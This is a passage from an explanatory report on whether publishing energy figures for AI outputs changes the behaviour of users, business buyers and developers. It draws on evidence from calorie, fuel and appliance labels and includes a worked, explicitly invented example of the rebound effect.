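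- *GPTFootprint* (2025) is a browser extension that displays ChatGPT's environmental cost during use. According to Giudici, Vitali and Brambilla (2026), in *Empowering Users toward Environmentally Sustainable Digital Practices*, people who tried it for seven days became more aware of that cost but changed their behaviour little, because they thought ChatGPT's usefulness outweighed it.
- Giudici and colleagues tested their own extension on ten people. Participants became more confident that they could act sustainably, but their wider environmental attitudes did not change. The pilot had no control group and did not measure whether they used AI differently.

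The studies suggest that energy information works best when people see it while choosing between models. A meter that only shows the energy an answer has used gives people less to act on. This conclusion is tentative because most of the studies are small and they differ in many other ways.

### Evidence from other labels

Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of more than 430 studies in which other environmental measures increased environmentally friendly behaviour by 2 to 12 percentage points, less than the 35-point jump in the British experiment. Financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked best, while education and feedback worked least well. An energy figure shown after each answer is a form of feedback.

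Advice can make feedback more useful. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), 233 university residents in Beijing received weekly reports on their electricity and hot water use. Reports with personalised suggestions written by a language model cut electricity use by 0.56 kilowatt-hours per room per day compared with text reports alone. Adding images to the reports brought no clear improvement. A video service could similarly suggest a lower resolution alongside the energy figure.

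Evidence from car buyers is less encouraging. Allcott and Knittel (2019), in *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, gave American car shoppers information about fuel costs in two experiments. The information had no significant effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought, even though they would pay for the fuel themselves.

Calorie labels have a small effect on what people order. A Cochrane review by Clarke and colleagues (2025) found that they reduced the calories people selected by an average of 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. A randomised trial reported by ScienceAlert, in which more than 10,000 American adults ordered from a simulated fast-food menu, suggests that environmental labels can also nudge people towards lower-carbon meals. The choices were hypothetical, as in the experiment by Starke and colleagues.

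Labels can also change products. A review of food labelling by Shangguan and colleagues (2019) found that manufacturers had reduced artificial trans fat by about 64% and sodium by about 9%, though only a few studies measured this. Many European appliances improved so much that the EU added classes above A, up to A+++, and began returning to a stricter A-to-G scale in 2021. The EU also banned the least efficient appliances, so the improvement was not due to the label alone.

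### Why AI is different

Appliance owners pay for the electricity their appliances use, but AI users rarely pay directly for the electricity their requests use. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a refrigerator that uses 100 kilowatt-hours less a year saves its owner $15. The electricity for an 80 Wh video clip costs about 1.2 cents, which the service pays. *The Electricity Cost of Everyday AI* (Zhang and Long, 2026) points out that a subscription makes the next prompt feel free.

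Saving energy may also mean accepting a worse result. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* contrasts this with switching light bulbs. An LED needs about 11 W to give as much light as a 75 W incandescent bulb, so the buyer gives up no brightness. A smaller AI model may give a worse answer, and users often can't judge in advance how much worse.

Many users cannot choose the model, for example when an image generator is built into software their employer bought. An AI service can also replace its model within months, whereas a refrigerator's label describes the same machine for years.

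AI labels have one advantage over appliance labels. People buy a refrigerator perhaps once a decade, but a chatbot user can often switch models with a click and can choose again for every task.

### The rebound objection

If outputs become cheaper or seem harmless, people may make so many more that total energy use rises. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect, and when it cancels out the whole saving, they call it the Jevons paradox. This invented example shows how the total can grow even as each clip becomes more efficient:

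| | Clips per month | Energy per clip | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | 80 Wh | 80 megawatt-hours |
| After | 3 million | 40 Wh | 120 megawatt-hours |

If energy per clip halves and the number of clips triples, total energy use rises by 50%. This alone doesn't show that the efficiency gain caused the rise, because the service might have grown anyway.

Suppose users would have made 2.5 million clips without the improvement. At 80 Wh each, those clips would have used 200 megawatt-hours, so the improvement saved 80 megawatt-hours. It would have saved 100 if users hadn't made the extra half a million clips, so the rebound cancelled out a fifth of the saving. The improvement would have increased total energy use only if users would have made fewer than 1.5 million clips without it.

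Lower prices could cause such a rebound, but they would come mostly from savings on chip time, not electricity. Saving 40 Wh of GPU energy cuts the electricity bill by only 0.6 cents. If the clip also needs half as much chip time, the service saves nearly three and a half minutes on an H100, worth about 11 cents at $2 an hour. The rebound could happen whether or not the company publishes its energy figures.

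Ebert and colleagues see some evidence of the Jevons paradox in AI, but say its extent is hard to prove without more data from developers. Even with figures for total energy use and the number of outputs, researchers would have to estimate how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

Disclosure could have its own rebound effect if a low figure reassures people. Patkar and colleagues asked survey participants how many ChatGPT prompts would use as much energy as one full iPhone charge. The researchers put the answer at 30 to 40, but more than half of the participants chose 100 or more, so they underestimated the energy used by a prompt. An accurate figure would be more likely to worry than reassure them, although people outside this small, technical group may have different expectations.

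People who choose an efficient model may also feel entitled to use it more. In the British experiment, they sent a median of 4.5 prompts, against 4 for those who chose the other model. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too weak to rule out a real effect. Patkar's team also warns that users who get a poor answer may repeat the task or switch to a stronger model, which could take more energy than using the stronger model from the start.

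### Business and public buyers

A large buyer can change many users' behaviour at once by choosing which models its staff can use. Defra, the British environment department, does this through general guidance. In *Sustainability*, it tells its teams to default to the smallest model that meets their needs, store answers to repeated requests and avoid AI where a simpler tool would do. Teams can follow this advice without energy figures, but figures would help them check whether the smaller model uses less electricity.

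Some companies have also tried to work out how much energy their AI use takes. Sustainable AI Group developed and tested CLEER, its method for estimating the energy use of closed models, with Etsy, Hg and Sovos. The work raised practical questions, such as which usage data a company has and what to do when it doesn't know the provider. The pilots show that some buyers want energy estimates, but not that they would switch models because of them.

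Buyers can use the sample procurement clause described earlier to ask for energy scores. There seems to be no published case of a contract being awarded because of a score, though most companies keep such decisions private.

Electricity costs alone are unlikely to make buyers switch models. If a company that orders 100,000 clips a year moves from a model that uses 80 Wh per clip to one that uses 20 Wh, it saves 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $900 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The supplier keeps that money unless it lowers its prices. An emissions target or a purchasing rule would give the buyer a stronger reason to switch.

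### Developers

Developers already have a financial reason to reduce computing. HeyGen, for example, used distillation to make its video generation more than ten times as fast, without any law requiring it to publish an energy figure. Google's claimed 33-fold reduction in energy for the median Gemini prompt came before it published the number, so publication cannot have caused the reduction, though measuring energy internally may have helped.

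Companies have barely begun to compete on published energy figures. Altman, Mistral, Google and Microsoft all released figures or estimates in the summer and early autumn of 2025, possibly in response to one another. But the figures weren't comparable, and Google doesn't seem to have updated its figure since. A mandatory, standardised figure might put more pressure on developers, as food labels apparently did on manufacturers, but nobody has tested this for AI.

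No major developer appears to have said publicly that it changed a default model or resolution to save energy. Such a change could matter more than a label. Zhang and Long classified 10,000 public chatbot conversations and judged that 41.8% needed only a small model or no language model at all. Matching the model to the task would save about 10% of the energy compared with using an ordinary large model for everything, and about 76% compared with using a reasoning model for everything. The classifications are preliminary and still need human checking.

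Changing a video service's default resolution could save more energy than labelling clips with their energy use. Suppose that all its users make WAN2.1 clips at 720p, which take 79 Wh each. If a label persuaded 6% of them to switch to 480p, at 18 Wh, the average per clip would fall to about 75 Wh. If the service instead made 480p the default and 80% of users kept it, the average would fall to about 30 Wh. The saving would be smaller if many users disliked the result and generated the clip again at 720p.
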